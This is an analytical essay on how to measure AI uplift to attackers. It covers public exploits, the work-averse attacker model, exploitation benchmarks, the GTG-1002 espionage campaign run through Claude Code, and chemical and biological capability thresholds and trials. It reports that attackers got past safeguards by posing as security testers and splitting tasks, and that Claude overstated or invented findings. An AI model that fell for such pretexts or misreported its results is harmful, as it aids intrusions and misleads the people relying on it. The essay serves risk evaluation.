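The same ransomware went from infecting a handful of organisations to infecting more than 200,000 computers once it had a better way to spread. The comparison isn't controlled, because the attackers seem to have installed the early versions by hand and may not have wanted a larger outbreak at that stage. But most of the difference is hard to explain without the exploit.

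WannaCry is therefore a poor example for anyone who wants to argue that expert skill doesn't matter. Stolen logins alone had done far less damage. What it shows is that an attacker can benefit from expert skill without having any, because somebody else has already done the work. The head of the National Audit Office called WannaCry "a relatively unsophisticated attack", which is a fair description of what the attackers had to do, though not of the exploit itself. (American prosecutors blame WannaCry on a team backed by the North Korean government, in the Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged in Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyberattacks*. That team may have had experts of its own. It still used the published exploit.)

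### When an inability argument expires

Suppose a developer in early 2017 had tested whether a model could help a novice write an exploit like EternalBlue. The model would have failed, and the developer might have concluded that novices couldn't use the model to launch a worldwide ransomware attack. In April, EternalBlue itself appeared online. The conclusion no longer followed, even though the model was no better at writing exploits, because an attacker could now download the part that the model couldn't write.

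In the invented example from the first section, the exploit route had a 0.2% chance of success. Suppose someone publishes an exploit that works on the half of targets that haven't installed the fix. The attacker no longer has to find a flaw or build an exploit. He still has a 50% chance of operating inside the network without getting caught, so his overall chance of success rises to 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, even though neither his skill nor the AI system has changed.

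An inability argument based on a missing skill therefore holds only if nobody has published the product of that skill. A developer who relies on such an argument should say which published tools were available when it ran the tests, and should reassess the argument when a major exploit leaks. Repeating the original test wouldn't reveal the new risk, because the model would still fail the test.

Once an exploit is public, sometimes anyone can use it and AI adds nothing. The people who broke into Equifax, for example, already had software that worked. But published code often needs adjusting or works only on certain versions. The FortiGate attacker largely failed to exploit known flaws when the simplest automated attacks didn't work. A model that could have explained the failures or told him which targets were worth trying would have helped him. The developer therefore needs to measure how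 much a model helps people who already have the published code.

### Why attackers reuse old exploits

Writing an exploit takes time and skill, and the attacker has to do most of the work before he knows whether it will earn him anything. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) base a theory of attackers' behaviour on this in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*. They assume that an attacker won't develop a new, complex exploit while his existing ones still give satisfactory results. The usual assumption in computer security is that an attacker will eventually exploit every flaw he can.

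Suppose N machines are potential targets, a fraction θ of them have a flaw that the attacker can exploit, and their owners patch at a constant rate λ. After time t the number still open to him is

N × θ × e^(−λt).

His income falls as this number falls, and at some point a new exploit becomes worth its cost. Allodi and colleagues calculate that the best time to introduce it is

T* = (1/δ) × log[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × (θ_new − θ_old) × N].

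Here C is the cost of developing the exploit, r is the income from each machine, and δ is the attacker's discount rate, which measures how much he prefers money now to money later. θ_old is the fraction of machines that his existing exploits can reach, and θ_new is the fraction he could reach after adding the new one. (The formula applies when the expression in square brackets is at least 1. It also assumes that keeping an old exploit working costs almost nothing.)

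If the new flaw is in the same version of the same software, the new exploit reaches no machines that the old one couldn't, so θ_new equals θ_old and the wait is at its longest. If the new exploit reaches many more machines, the attacker should move sooner. A cheaper exploit also shortens the wait. When θ_new equals θ_old, halving the exploit's cost, C, brings T* forward by (log 2)/δ, whatever C was originally.

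Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions on Symantec's records of attacks against more than a million computers. They collected the records in July 2013, with up to three years of data for each machine. When they compared pairs of attacks on similar machines, they found that the later attack usually used the same flaw as the earlier one. The later attack became more likely to use a new flaw only when the two were around 800 days apart, and even at 1,000 days about 20% of attacks still used the same exploits. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the work, put the typical life of an exploit at two years.

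The researchers expected attackers to use only one exploit for each version of a program. The one clear exception they found was Internet Explorer 7, in which attackers had used two different flaws. They compared the published code for the two exploits and found that the second was essentially a rearrangement of the first with different variable names, so it had taken almost no effort to write. This supports the idea that the effort of writing new exploits is what holds attackers back. The results for server software were less clear.

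The regression explained only about 10% of the variation in how many machines each pair of attacks hit, so work aversion leaves most of that variation unexplained. Allodi and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that very few people can write good exploits and those people are busy. They think the active underground market in exploits makes this unlikely, but they can't rule it out. The data were also less likely to include attacks through completely new flaws, because Symantec recorded an attack when it matched a known signature.

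AI affects this model mainly through C, the cost of writing an exploit. If an AI system greatly lowers C, attackers should replace old exploits sooner and use a wider range of flaws. An AI system that is bad at writing exploits does not change C.

### What a government hacker said about zero-days

Allodi and colleagues studied mass attackers, who target large numbers of ordinary machines. They say that specialised groups attacking a few valuable targets have the resources to look for zero-days, so a developer worried about an attack on a power grid might dismiss the study's findings as irrelevant.

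Rob Joyce, then head of the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, offered a different view of such groups in his talk *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (Joyce, 2016) at a security conference in San Francisco on 27 January 2016. Reporters quoted him in slightly different words. Engadget's *Zero-day exploits aren't as important to the NSA as you think* (2016) reports that he rejected the idea that governments run on an "engine of zero-days" that works like a master key. The Register (2016) reports him saying that using zero-days was "not that common" and that persistence and focus would get an attacker into a big corporate network without one. Both The Register and Government Technology quote him as saying that there are "so many more vectors that are easier, less risky". His examples included unpatched known flaws and spear phishing.

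The word "risky" suggests a motive besides saving effort. A zero-day is valuable only while nobody else knows about it, and each use gives the victim a chance to discover it. A government with a stock of zero-days therefore has good reason to try a known flaw first.

Joyce was in a position to know, but he was one official describing secret work in public. Bruce Schneier, in the Schneier on Security blog post *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense*, found the talk full of good information and said the most important question was why the NSA had Joyce give it. An agency that collects zero-days might want people to worry less about them. The following year's leak also suggests that the NSA had powerful exploits. Joyce didn't deny this; he claimed only that they made up a small part of the work. The allegations about Equifax fit his account, though they concern a different government.

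He was also talking about "big corporate networks", which usually contain an unpatched machine, so his remarks are weaker evidence about small, carefully maintained networks.

### How well AI exploits known and unknown flaws

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) compares an AI system's ability to exploit known software flaws with its ability to find and exploit them unaided. The researchers tested an agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that could use software tools and act on the results. It exploited 13 of 15 publicly disclosed flaws (87%) when given their public descriptions, but only one (7%) without them.

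With only 15 flaws, the success rates are uncertain, roughly 62% to 96% with the descriptions and 1% to 30% without. These ranges don't overlap, so the descriptions clearly made a difference. GPT-4 might have seen some of the flaws in its training data, but 11 of them became public after that data ended, and it exploited nine of those.

GPT-4 is several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of how dangerous a current model is, but they show how misleading a single test can be. A developer who had tested only whether the model could discover flaws would have recorded a 7% success rate and might have called it harmless. An attacker who could read a public warning would still have had a tool that worked on most of the flaws. Even the 7% isn't quite a measure of finding new flaws, because other people had already found these, and the agent was searching software that definitely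 contained one.

In 2025 the gap was still large. *BountyBench* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 40 flaws for which companies had paid the people who reported them. With up to three attempts at each, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited 67.5% of them when it had a description, but found and exploited only 5% when it didn't. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested only the easier task, on 1,507 known flaws. It gave agents a description and the faulty code, and asked for an input that triggered the flaw, which is only the first step in exploiting it. The best agent in the original study succeeded on 11.9%. In early 2026 Anthropic reported 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, although part of a rise like this can come from a better testing setup.

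Discovery has improved as well. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software, and Guru and colleagues describe the later Claude Mythos Preview as approaching the most skilled human researchers. The gap has narrowed a great deal since 2024 for the strongest models. It is hard to say by how much, because a count of discoveries doesn't show how many flaws the model missed. Researchers can count the misses in a benchmark of known flaws, but not in ordinary software, where the total number of flaws is unknown.

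Weaker models may fail a discovery test but exploit known flaws well, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on BountyBench. The easiest way to improve such a test is to run it again with the flaw's public description included. If the model still fails, the developer has much better evidence that it can't exploit the flaw.

### How long a known flaw stays useful

An attacker can use a known flaw from the day he has a working exploit until the day the target installs the fix. If he has the exploit E days after the flaw is announced and the target installs the fix R days after the announcement, he has R − E days to attack, or none if E is larger than R.

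Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw. It also found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the American government lists as known to be exploited. The median time to a full fix was 43 days, up from 32 the year before.

The median presumably covers only the fixed flaws, because it can't cover all of them with 74% still open. If so, organisations had fully fixed about 13% of the listed flaws by day 43. This probably makes them look more exposed than they were, because a company that patched 99 of its 100 affected machines hasn't fully fixed the flaw. But an attacker may need only one unpatched machine, as happened at Equifax.

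Allodi and colleagues cite an older study in which owners could take more than six months to patch 90% of vulnerable machines. If owners patched a constant share of the remaining machines each day, patching half of them would take at least 55 days. About 44% would still be unpatched after 66 days, the time between the Apache Struts warning and the start of the theft from Equifax.

AI can make a known flaw more useful to criminals by shortening the time it takes to write an exploit. Suppose a criminal normally needs 30 days to get a working exploit, and an AI system cuts this to two (both figures are invented). Against a company that patches on day 43, he now has 41 days to attack instead of 13. Against one that patches on day 20, he has 18 days instead of none, so the AI system has exposed this company to him without discovering a new flaw. A test that records only whether a model can eventually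 write an exploit would miss this, so evaluators should also record how long it takes.

The effect will be largest for announced flaws with no released working code, and smallest for flaws like the one at Equifax, for which a working exploit existed within two days.

Installing one fix doesn't close the route for long, because researchers keep finding flaws. Suppose they announce ten serious flaws a year in the software a company uses, at random times, and the company takes the same number of days to fix each one. The average number open at any moment is 10 × (days to fix) ÷ 365, and the chance that at least one is open is 1 − e^(−that number):

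| Days to fix each flaw | Average number open | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 1.18 | 69% |
| 32 | 0.88 | 58% |
| 5 | 0.14 | 13% |

The ten flaws are invented, and some would have no usable exploit. But the figures show how much a defender gains from speed, and why an attacker who wants one particular company might wait. Even the company that takes five days is exposed ten times a year, though the attacker must have an exploit ready within five days each time. So a model that quickly turns announcements into exploits would help him a great deal.

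If the company installs every fix on the day it comes out, or keeps the affected machines where outsiders can't reach them, waiting for flaws to be announced no longer helps the attacker. The attacker then needs either an unannounced flaw or a route that doesn't use a flaw. The developer's test of discovery becomes relevant to finding an unannounced flaw, but the attackers behind WannaCry were already using the other route in February 2017, when they spread their ransomware with stolen logins.

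## A state-backed spying campaign that used common tools

Like the Chinese military's alleged theft from Equifax, a spying campaign in September 2025 relied on ordinary methods, but this time an AI agent carried out most of it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002.

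The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but didn't give a number. If there were three to six, the success rate was 10% to 20%, though some intrusions may have gone unconfirmed. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, also testified that most of the attempts failed.

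The attackers connected Claude to openly available tools of the kind that companies use to test their own security. The software they wrote themselves mainly passed instructions and results between the AI agents and the tools. To get past Claude's safeguards, they pretended to be security testers and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Graham said the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques.

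The group may also have exploited a vulnerability that nobody had reported. Anthropic describes an intrusion in which Claude found a flaw in the target's systems and wrote code to exploit it. The flaw was of a familiar type, so a test of finding and exploiting ordinary flaws would have measured a skill this group used. The campaign is evidence against testing only the most difficult kinds of discovery, but not against testing discovery at all.

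### How much of the work the AI did

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from studying a network to breaking into it, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take. In a summary with the same title, Anthropic (2025) says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. In the intrusion described above, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

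If the operators' time is what limits the number of attacks, and AI takes over a share *a* of the work on each target, one operator can attack

1 / (1 − a)

times as many targets as before. That is five times as many at 80% and ten times at 90%. Graham estimated that one person with Claude did the work of a 10-person team, which matches the upper figure, although both estimates come from Anthropic.

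Neither estimate seems to include the work of building the system that directed the AI agents. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said people did this work and that it was the hardest part. A group with 30 targets can spread that effort over all of them, while a novice would have to make the same effort before his first attack.

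Some experts think Anthropic overstated how much Claude did by itself. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubts that Claude did 90% of the work. She thinks the campaign was closer to advanced automation, and that existing software could have saved a similar amount of work. The percentage matters for estimating uplift, because an operator could attack ten times as many targets if Claude did 90% of the work, but only twice as many if it did 50%. Live Science reports that, for most experts, the attack's significance doesn't depend on which figure is right.

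Anthropic concedes that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its results. For example, Claude claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Toby Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggests that such errors may explain why so few of the attacks succeeded. Good defences could also explain it, and Anthropic hasn't published enough detail to tell the two apart.

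Klein told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". When Republican members of Congress asked Anthropic to testify, they similarly called the operation "partially autonomous" in the headline of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). The day after publishing its summary, Anthropic corrected a claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. Claude had made thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

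### What outsiders can check

Anthropic didn't publish indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses the attackers used. Security companies usually include these when they report an attack so that other organisations can search their own records for them. Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, points out that without these indicators, other organisations can't tell whether the same group attacked them. The Stack, a technology news site, notes that Anthropic didn't name any of the security tools either, and quotes a security specialist known as djnn who says little in the report is verifiable. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but said outsiders still don't know which tasks AI accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done.

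Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others. This helps those organisations defend themselves, but it doesn't let anyone else check Anthropic's account.

The evidence for Chinese state sponsorship is also mostly private. Anthropic says it has high confidence in the link, based on the group's network infrastructure, choice of targets and working hours, which showed breaks for lunch and days off on Chinese public holidays. Working hours are weak evidence by themselves, because they fit many people in the same time zone and a careful attacker could fake them. Klein says he can't reveal everything that pointed to China. MITRE, which lists the campaign in its public catalogue, describes the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus".

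Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Anthropic has an interest in how people interpret the attack, and Graham used his testimony to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. But Meta also had an interest, because it had released open models.

The critics mostly accept that the group used common tools. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and that defenders could already detect them. If he is right, a well-resourced group got into several important organisations with ordinary methods. That would make the campaign less technically impressive but a better example of technique substitution. The critics are relying on Anthropic's description, though, so they haven't independently confirmed that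 the tools were ordinary.

### Why a skilled group would use common tools

The FortiGate attacker exploited weak passwords at least partly because he couldn't do anything more difficult. That explanation is less likely for a state-backed group. Anthropic doesn't say why GTG-1002 chose common tools, but cost, speed and deniability are plausible reasons.

The risk of losing a zero-day can make common tools the better choice, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose an attack has a 15% chance of success with common tools and a 60% chance with a zero-day. Against a target worth $1 million to the attacker, the zero-day adds 0.45 × $1 million = $450,000 in expected value. But if each use carries a 20% chance of discovery, and the zero-day would be worth $5 million in later attacks, using it costs $1 million on average. The attacker does better with common tools unless the target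 is worth more than about $2.2 million.

Common tools also save time because others have already written and tested them. GTG-1002 attacked several targets at once, and developing a special method for each would have slowed it down.

Common tools can give attackers deniability because anyone can download them, whereas a custom program may link an attack to the group that wrote it. However, GTG-1002 was not very careful about deniability. It ran its attacks through Anthropic, an American company that could watch what it was doing and noticed within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that the group must have wanted to be seen, perhaps to send Washington a message. A simpler explanation is that Claude was the best model available to it. Graham told Congress as much, though an Anthropic employee would be expected to say so.

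Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has better evidence that groups with expert methods also use ordinary ones. GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking spies, used Claude to search for zero-days around the clock and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month, but it got in with weak or stolen credentials in some of its intrusions. GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to the Russian state, got in mainly through phishing, even though it had its own malware and a kit for breaking into phones.

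AI could also give skilled attackers less reason to rely on common tools by making custom ones easier to replace. Custom malware used to lose much of its value once security companies learned to detect it. The Russian group, GTG-20006, had AI agents that checked whether its malware was being detected and rewrote it until it escaped detection again.

Goemans and colleagues' safety-case template also doesn't cover help given to a group like this, because it defines uplift as raising an attacker to a higher tier of skill. A well-resourced state is already in the top tier, so by that definition no AI system can give it any uplift. If Graham's estimate is right, Claude let one of the group's operators do the work of ten people. That wouldn't count as uplift under the template, but it would under the broader notion that Goemans and colleagues call for.

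### Whether coordination set the campaign apart

GTG-1002 had the maximum risk score in the study of banned accounts by Guru and colleagues, but its 30 techniques, spread over 13 of the 14 tactics, were comparable to those of dozens of medium-risk accounts. They conclude that the group stood out for using an AI agent to link many steps into one operation and decide what to do next. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, likewise told Live Science that the attacks themselves were "trivial" and that the AI's coordination of them was frightening.

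The risk score is weak evidence for this, because it also reflects who the attacker is and how much harm they do or could do. A state-backed group that broke into government agencies would score highly on both even if people had coordinated every step. GTG-1002 also used AI to move between machines inside victims' networks, which few of the accounts did, so this technique may explain part of its score. The group's impact is also uncertain, because Guru and colleagues say it compromised critical infrastructure, but Anthropic originally mentioned only technology companies and government agencies among the important victims of the successful intrusions.

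However, there is a good theoretical reason to think coordination matters. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and an AI agent has a 90% chance of completing each one. Its chance of completing all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If it notices every failure and can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, it completes 99% of the steps and about 82% of the attacks. If it notices only half its failures, it completes about 32% of the attacks. Claude's tendency to claim success when it had failed was therefore a serious weakness in coordination, and the people who checked its work compensated for it.

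Evaluators could test this by giving a model each step separately, with everything it would need from the earlier steps, and multiplying the success rates. They would then have it attempt the whole attack on the same simulated network. If it succeeds less often than the multiplied rates predict, it is probably losing track of information or failing to notice its mistakes. If it succeeds more often, it is probably recovering from failures or finding other ways through. Tests of long attack sequences already exist, but this comparison would separate coordination from skill at the individual steps.

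To answer Easterly's question about standard tools, the evaluators should give some participants the same tools and conventional automation but no AI. They should count intrusions across several simulated organisations, as in a test based on the FortiGate campaign, but here they should calculate the number per hour of each participant's own time.

A model that fails this test could still be dangerous, because people can coordinate an attack themselves and use the model for individual steps. Failing would support an inability argument only for harms that need more coordination than the attackers can manage, such as one person attacking dozens of organisations at once.

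The evaluators would also have to decide whether participants must build the system that directs the AI agents. GTG-1002 had to build its own, which most novices probably couldn't have done. But Anthropic reported in September 2026 that every class of attacker it investigated now works similarly, and that anyone can download software that does much of the same job. Participants should therefore get that software at the start.

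## Existing biological agents instead of new ones

Someone who wants to spread disease or poison can use an existing biological or chemical agent instead of designing a new one, just as a hacker can often use a known flaw instead of finding a new one. AI developers often set separate thresholds for new and existing agents, and a model may fall short of the threshold for new agents while giving real help with existing ones. How much that matters depends partly on how hard existing agents are to use, and two religious groups had very different experiences with them.

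### The Rajneeshees and Aum Shinrikyo

In 1984, leaders of the Rajneeshee commune in Oregon tried to keep local people from voting so that the commune's candidates would win a county election. They used a common bacterium to give customers of ten restaurants food poisoning. The attack made 751 people ill and put 45 in hospital, but nobody died. It is still the largest bioterrorist attack in American history.

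*Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998), a history of the criminal use of biological agents since 1900, covers the attack. The commune ran its own medical clinic and laboratory, so its members already had the routine skills the plot needed. Their aim was also modest, since making voters ill for a few days would have been enough.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had far more money, several trained scientists and a wish to kill on a large scale. Its biological programme also relied on existing agents and failed, but its chemical programme succeeded, and on 20 March 1995 the cult released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo underground. Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, puts the toll at thirteen dead and more than 5,500 injured.

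*Aum Shinrikyo*, by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), investigated the difficulties the cult ran into. The research drew on extensive interviews with key members, some of them on death row, according to *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* by NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, attributed the difference between the cult's biological and chemical work to the kind of skill involved. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that biology takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas a person with the right training in chemistry can follow a recipe. Aum's lead biologist, Seiichi Endo, had trained in virology.

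Aum's biological programme therefore failed mostly because the cult lacked practical skill. Aum wasn't trying to invent an agent, so a test of whether an AI system could design one would have measured something it didn't need. It would have been more useful to test whether the system could help a scientist working outside his field notice and correct his mistakes. Even without that help, Aum killed people because it also had a chemical route.

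The two cases also show that existing agents aren't necessarily easy to use. The Rajneeshees had enough skill for a mild agent and a small aim, but Aum, despite better resources, didn't have enough for what it wanted to do.

Such attacks are so rare that neither case is typical. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) cites predictions by several senior American public figures and political scientists that a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons would occur within five or ten years. In a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic still describes terrorist attacks with chemical and biological weapons as rare, with limited casualties. This record could mean that few people want to carry out such attacks, or that those who want to can't. AI can do little to change the first but might well change the second, so the record shouldn't reassure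 a developer much unless they know which explanation is correct.

### What the thresholds cover

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 defines two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for non-novel weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage and to use it. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can substitute for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. A well-resourced team could use such a model for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

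OpenAI draws a similar line in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), but Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) does not distinguish new agents from old ones:

| Developer | Threshold | Attacker | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Significantly helps with a non-novel weapon |
| Anthropic | CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Replaces a world-leading specialist in work on a novel weapon |
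| OpenAI | High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Gives meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat |
| OpenAI | Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Enables the expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a regulated or novel one without human intervention |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift 1 | Actors with low to moderate resources | Gives uplift that adds expected harm on a severe scale |

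DeepMind's threshold depends on the harm, so an attacker can't avoid it by choosing an older agent. But evaluators get less guidance from it on what to test, and a developer could still check it with tests that cover only one route to that harm.

CB-1 and CB-2 differ in the attacker as well as the agent, so a model that greatly helped skilled teams with existing agents, but helped beginners very little, would cross neither threshold as worded. Such a model is plausible, since chemists who tested Mythos 5 found that it gave more help to people with more expertise. This gap matters less in practice while Anthropic applies its CB-1 safeguards to all its most capable models, because those safeguards block the same requests whoever makes them.

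CB-2 depends on whether a model can replace a specialist, but a model could help an expert team a lot without replacing anybody. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' published terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that an earlier version focused on assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification, but a model that makes such teams faster and more likely to succeed seems to fit the earlier wording better.

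### Why failing CB-2 says little about CB-1

The two thresholds need different evidence. For CB-1, Anthropic expects an attack by non-experts to take months and involve dozens of questions to the model, so the ideal evidence would be a long trial in which beginners attempted harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty, some with the model and some without. For CB-2, evaluators would want to compare teams that include a leading specialist with teams that have the model instead.

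Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2. One of its two main reasons was that the model was weak at open-ended ideation. It reliably recombined and extended published knowledge, but rarely produced anything that reviewers considered new. This is a good reason to doubt that it could design a novel weapon, but it is almost irrelevant to existing agents, because someone who uses one can rely on published work.

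Anthropic's other reason was poor strategic judgement. Mythos 5 carried out plans after detecting flaws in them, gave overly optimistic timelines, and missed how errors build up over a long project. These weaknesses would also hinder work with an existing agent, and might hinder a beginner more than an expert, because a beginner is less likely to notice that the plan is wrong. Failing CB-2 is therefore some evidence about CB-1, but only to the extent that the failure comes from weaknesses that matter on both routes.

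The red team also found that Mythos 5 favoured complex designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work. An attacker who followed its suggestions might therefore miss an easier route. This would give some protection against a beginner, but not against someone who had already chosen a simple approach and only wanted help carrying it out.

Passing CB-2 wouldn't strictly prove that a model meets CB-1 either. The model might replace a world-leading specialist on a team of good scientists who know what to ask, and still be of limited use to a person who can't follow its answers.

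### How Anthropic judged its models

Anthropic's best direct comparison for non-novel weapons is a 2025 planning trial. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans.

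Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, compared with 25% for the control group, an uplift of 2.53 times. For the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, the uplift was 1.70 times. Anthropic had set the threshold for stronger safeguards at 2.8 times, or a score of 70%. But the 63% had a margin of error of plus or minus 13 percentage points, so the true uplift could have been from about 2.0 to 3.0 times, even ignoring uncertainty in the control group's score. Every participant with Opus 4 also made critical mistakes in the plan.

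Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards, and has since required them for all models with similar or greater general capabilities. It runs these expensive trials only on weaker models, to decide whether they can do without the safeguards. Anthropic therefore no longer argues that its best models are unable to help with non-novel weapons. It makes that argument only for novel weapons, which are the harder route for most attackers.

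Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities by default, and test scores played only a supporting role in that decision. In two automated tests of long virology tasks, the threshold for notable capability was 0.80. Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on the first and 0.77 on the second, where two earlier Claude models had scored 0.81 and 0.82. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers, which often left out small steps that earned marks, rather than to a real loss of ability. A developer who relied on that score alone might have concluded that Mythos 5 was safer than the earlier models.

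The decision on CB-2 was much closer. In one test, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished data on genetic sequences and asked Mythos 5 to predict how sequences would perform and to design better ones. Dyno had already given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in this field. Mythos 5 beat at least three-quarters of them on average at design and at least nine-tenths at prediction. Anthropic still doesn't consider this skill sufficient for designing novel agents.

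The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might have crossed the threshold came from an exercise in planning how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Three plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists each worked with an expert in using language models. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams. The teams produced their plans in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

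Anthropic takes the result to suggest that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. With six teams this is uncertain. If specialists and generalists had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance

3/6 × 2/5 = 20%

of the time. That fits the idea that the model had removed the difference, but a real advantage for the specialists could also have gone unnoticed in so small a group. All six teams had the model, too, so the exercise can't show how far apart they would have been without it.

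In a separate trial, five teams used Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic biological attack. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps when examined closely. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was near the border of CB-2 and could probably speed up expert teams and materially raise their chances of success. Anthropic gives only vetted users access to Mythos 5. It released the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with extra biological safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology queries at launch.

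Later verdicts were similar. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes how much that judgement depends on evaluations run with people, which are slow and hard for outsiders to repeat. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September 2026, reaches the same verdict for that model. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic also treats the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

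There is little evidence of what attackers do with the strongest models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but none of those cases involved a Fable or Mythos model. This doesn't show that attackers had no use for these models, because Mythos was available only to vetted users and Fable came out late in that period with most biology blocked.

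### Expert questions and beginners in a laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test, by Götting and colleagues (2025), is an attempt to measure practical biological skill, which could matter for both routes. It has 322 questions, many with images, about problems that arise in virology laboratories. Virologists answering questions in their own specialities, with internet access, averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, better than 94% of the virologists.

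Newer models have scored even higher in Anthropic's own runs of the test, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 48.3% and Mythos 5 at 56%. Anthropic now reports the score only to track the trend, because all the models it lists are above the human baseline.

A developer learns from the test mainly about an attacker who already works in a laboratory, runs into a problem and can describe it well. Aum's scientists might have been in that position. The developer learns less about a beginner, who may not realise that anything has gone wrong or may send the model a photograph of the wrong thing. In the test, the model also receives a clear question with the relevant facts, which is part of what an expert would otherwise have to supply.

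A low score would also be weak evidence of inability. The virologists who averaged 22.1% presumably do their jobs well enough, so a person doesn't need to answer most of these questions correctly to succeed in a laboratory.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models or with the internet alone. The participants then attempted harmless tasks in a real laboratory, chosen to stand in for the practical skills that worry biosecurity experts. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

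These percentages fit four successes among 77 people with AI and five among 76 without it, so one more success with AI, or one fewer without it, would have made the two rates almost equal. A standard calculation from those counts gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's, so the results don't rule out that AI nearly tripled a beginner's chance of completing the sequence. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

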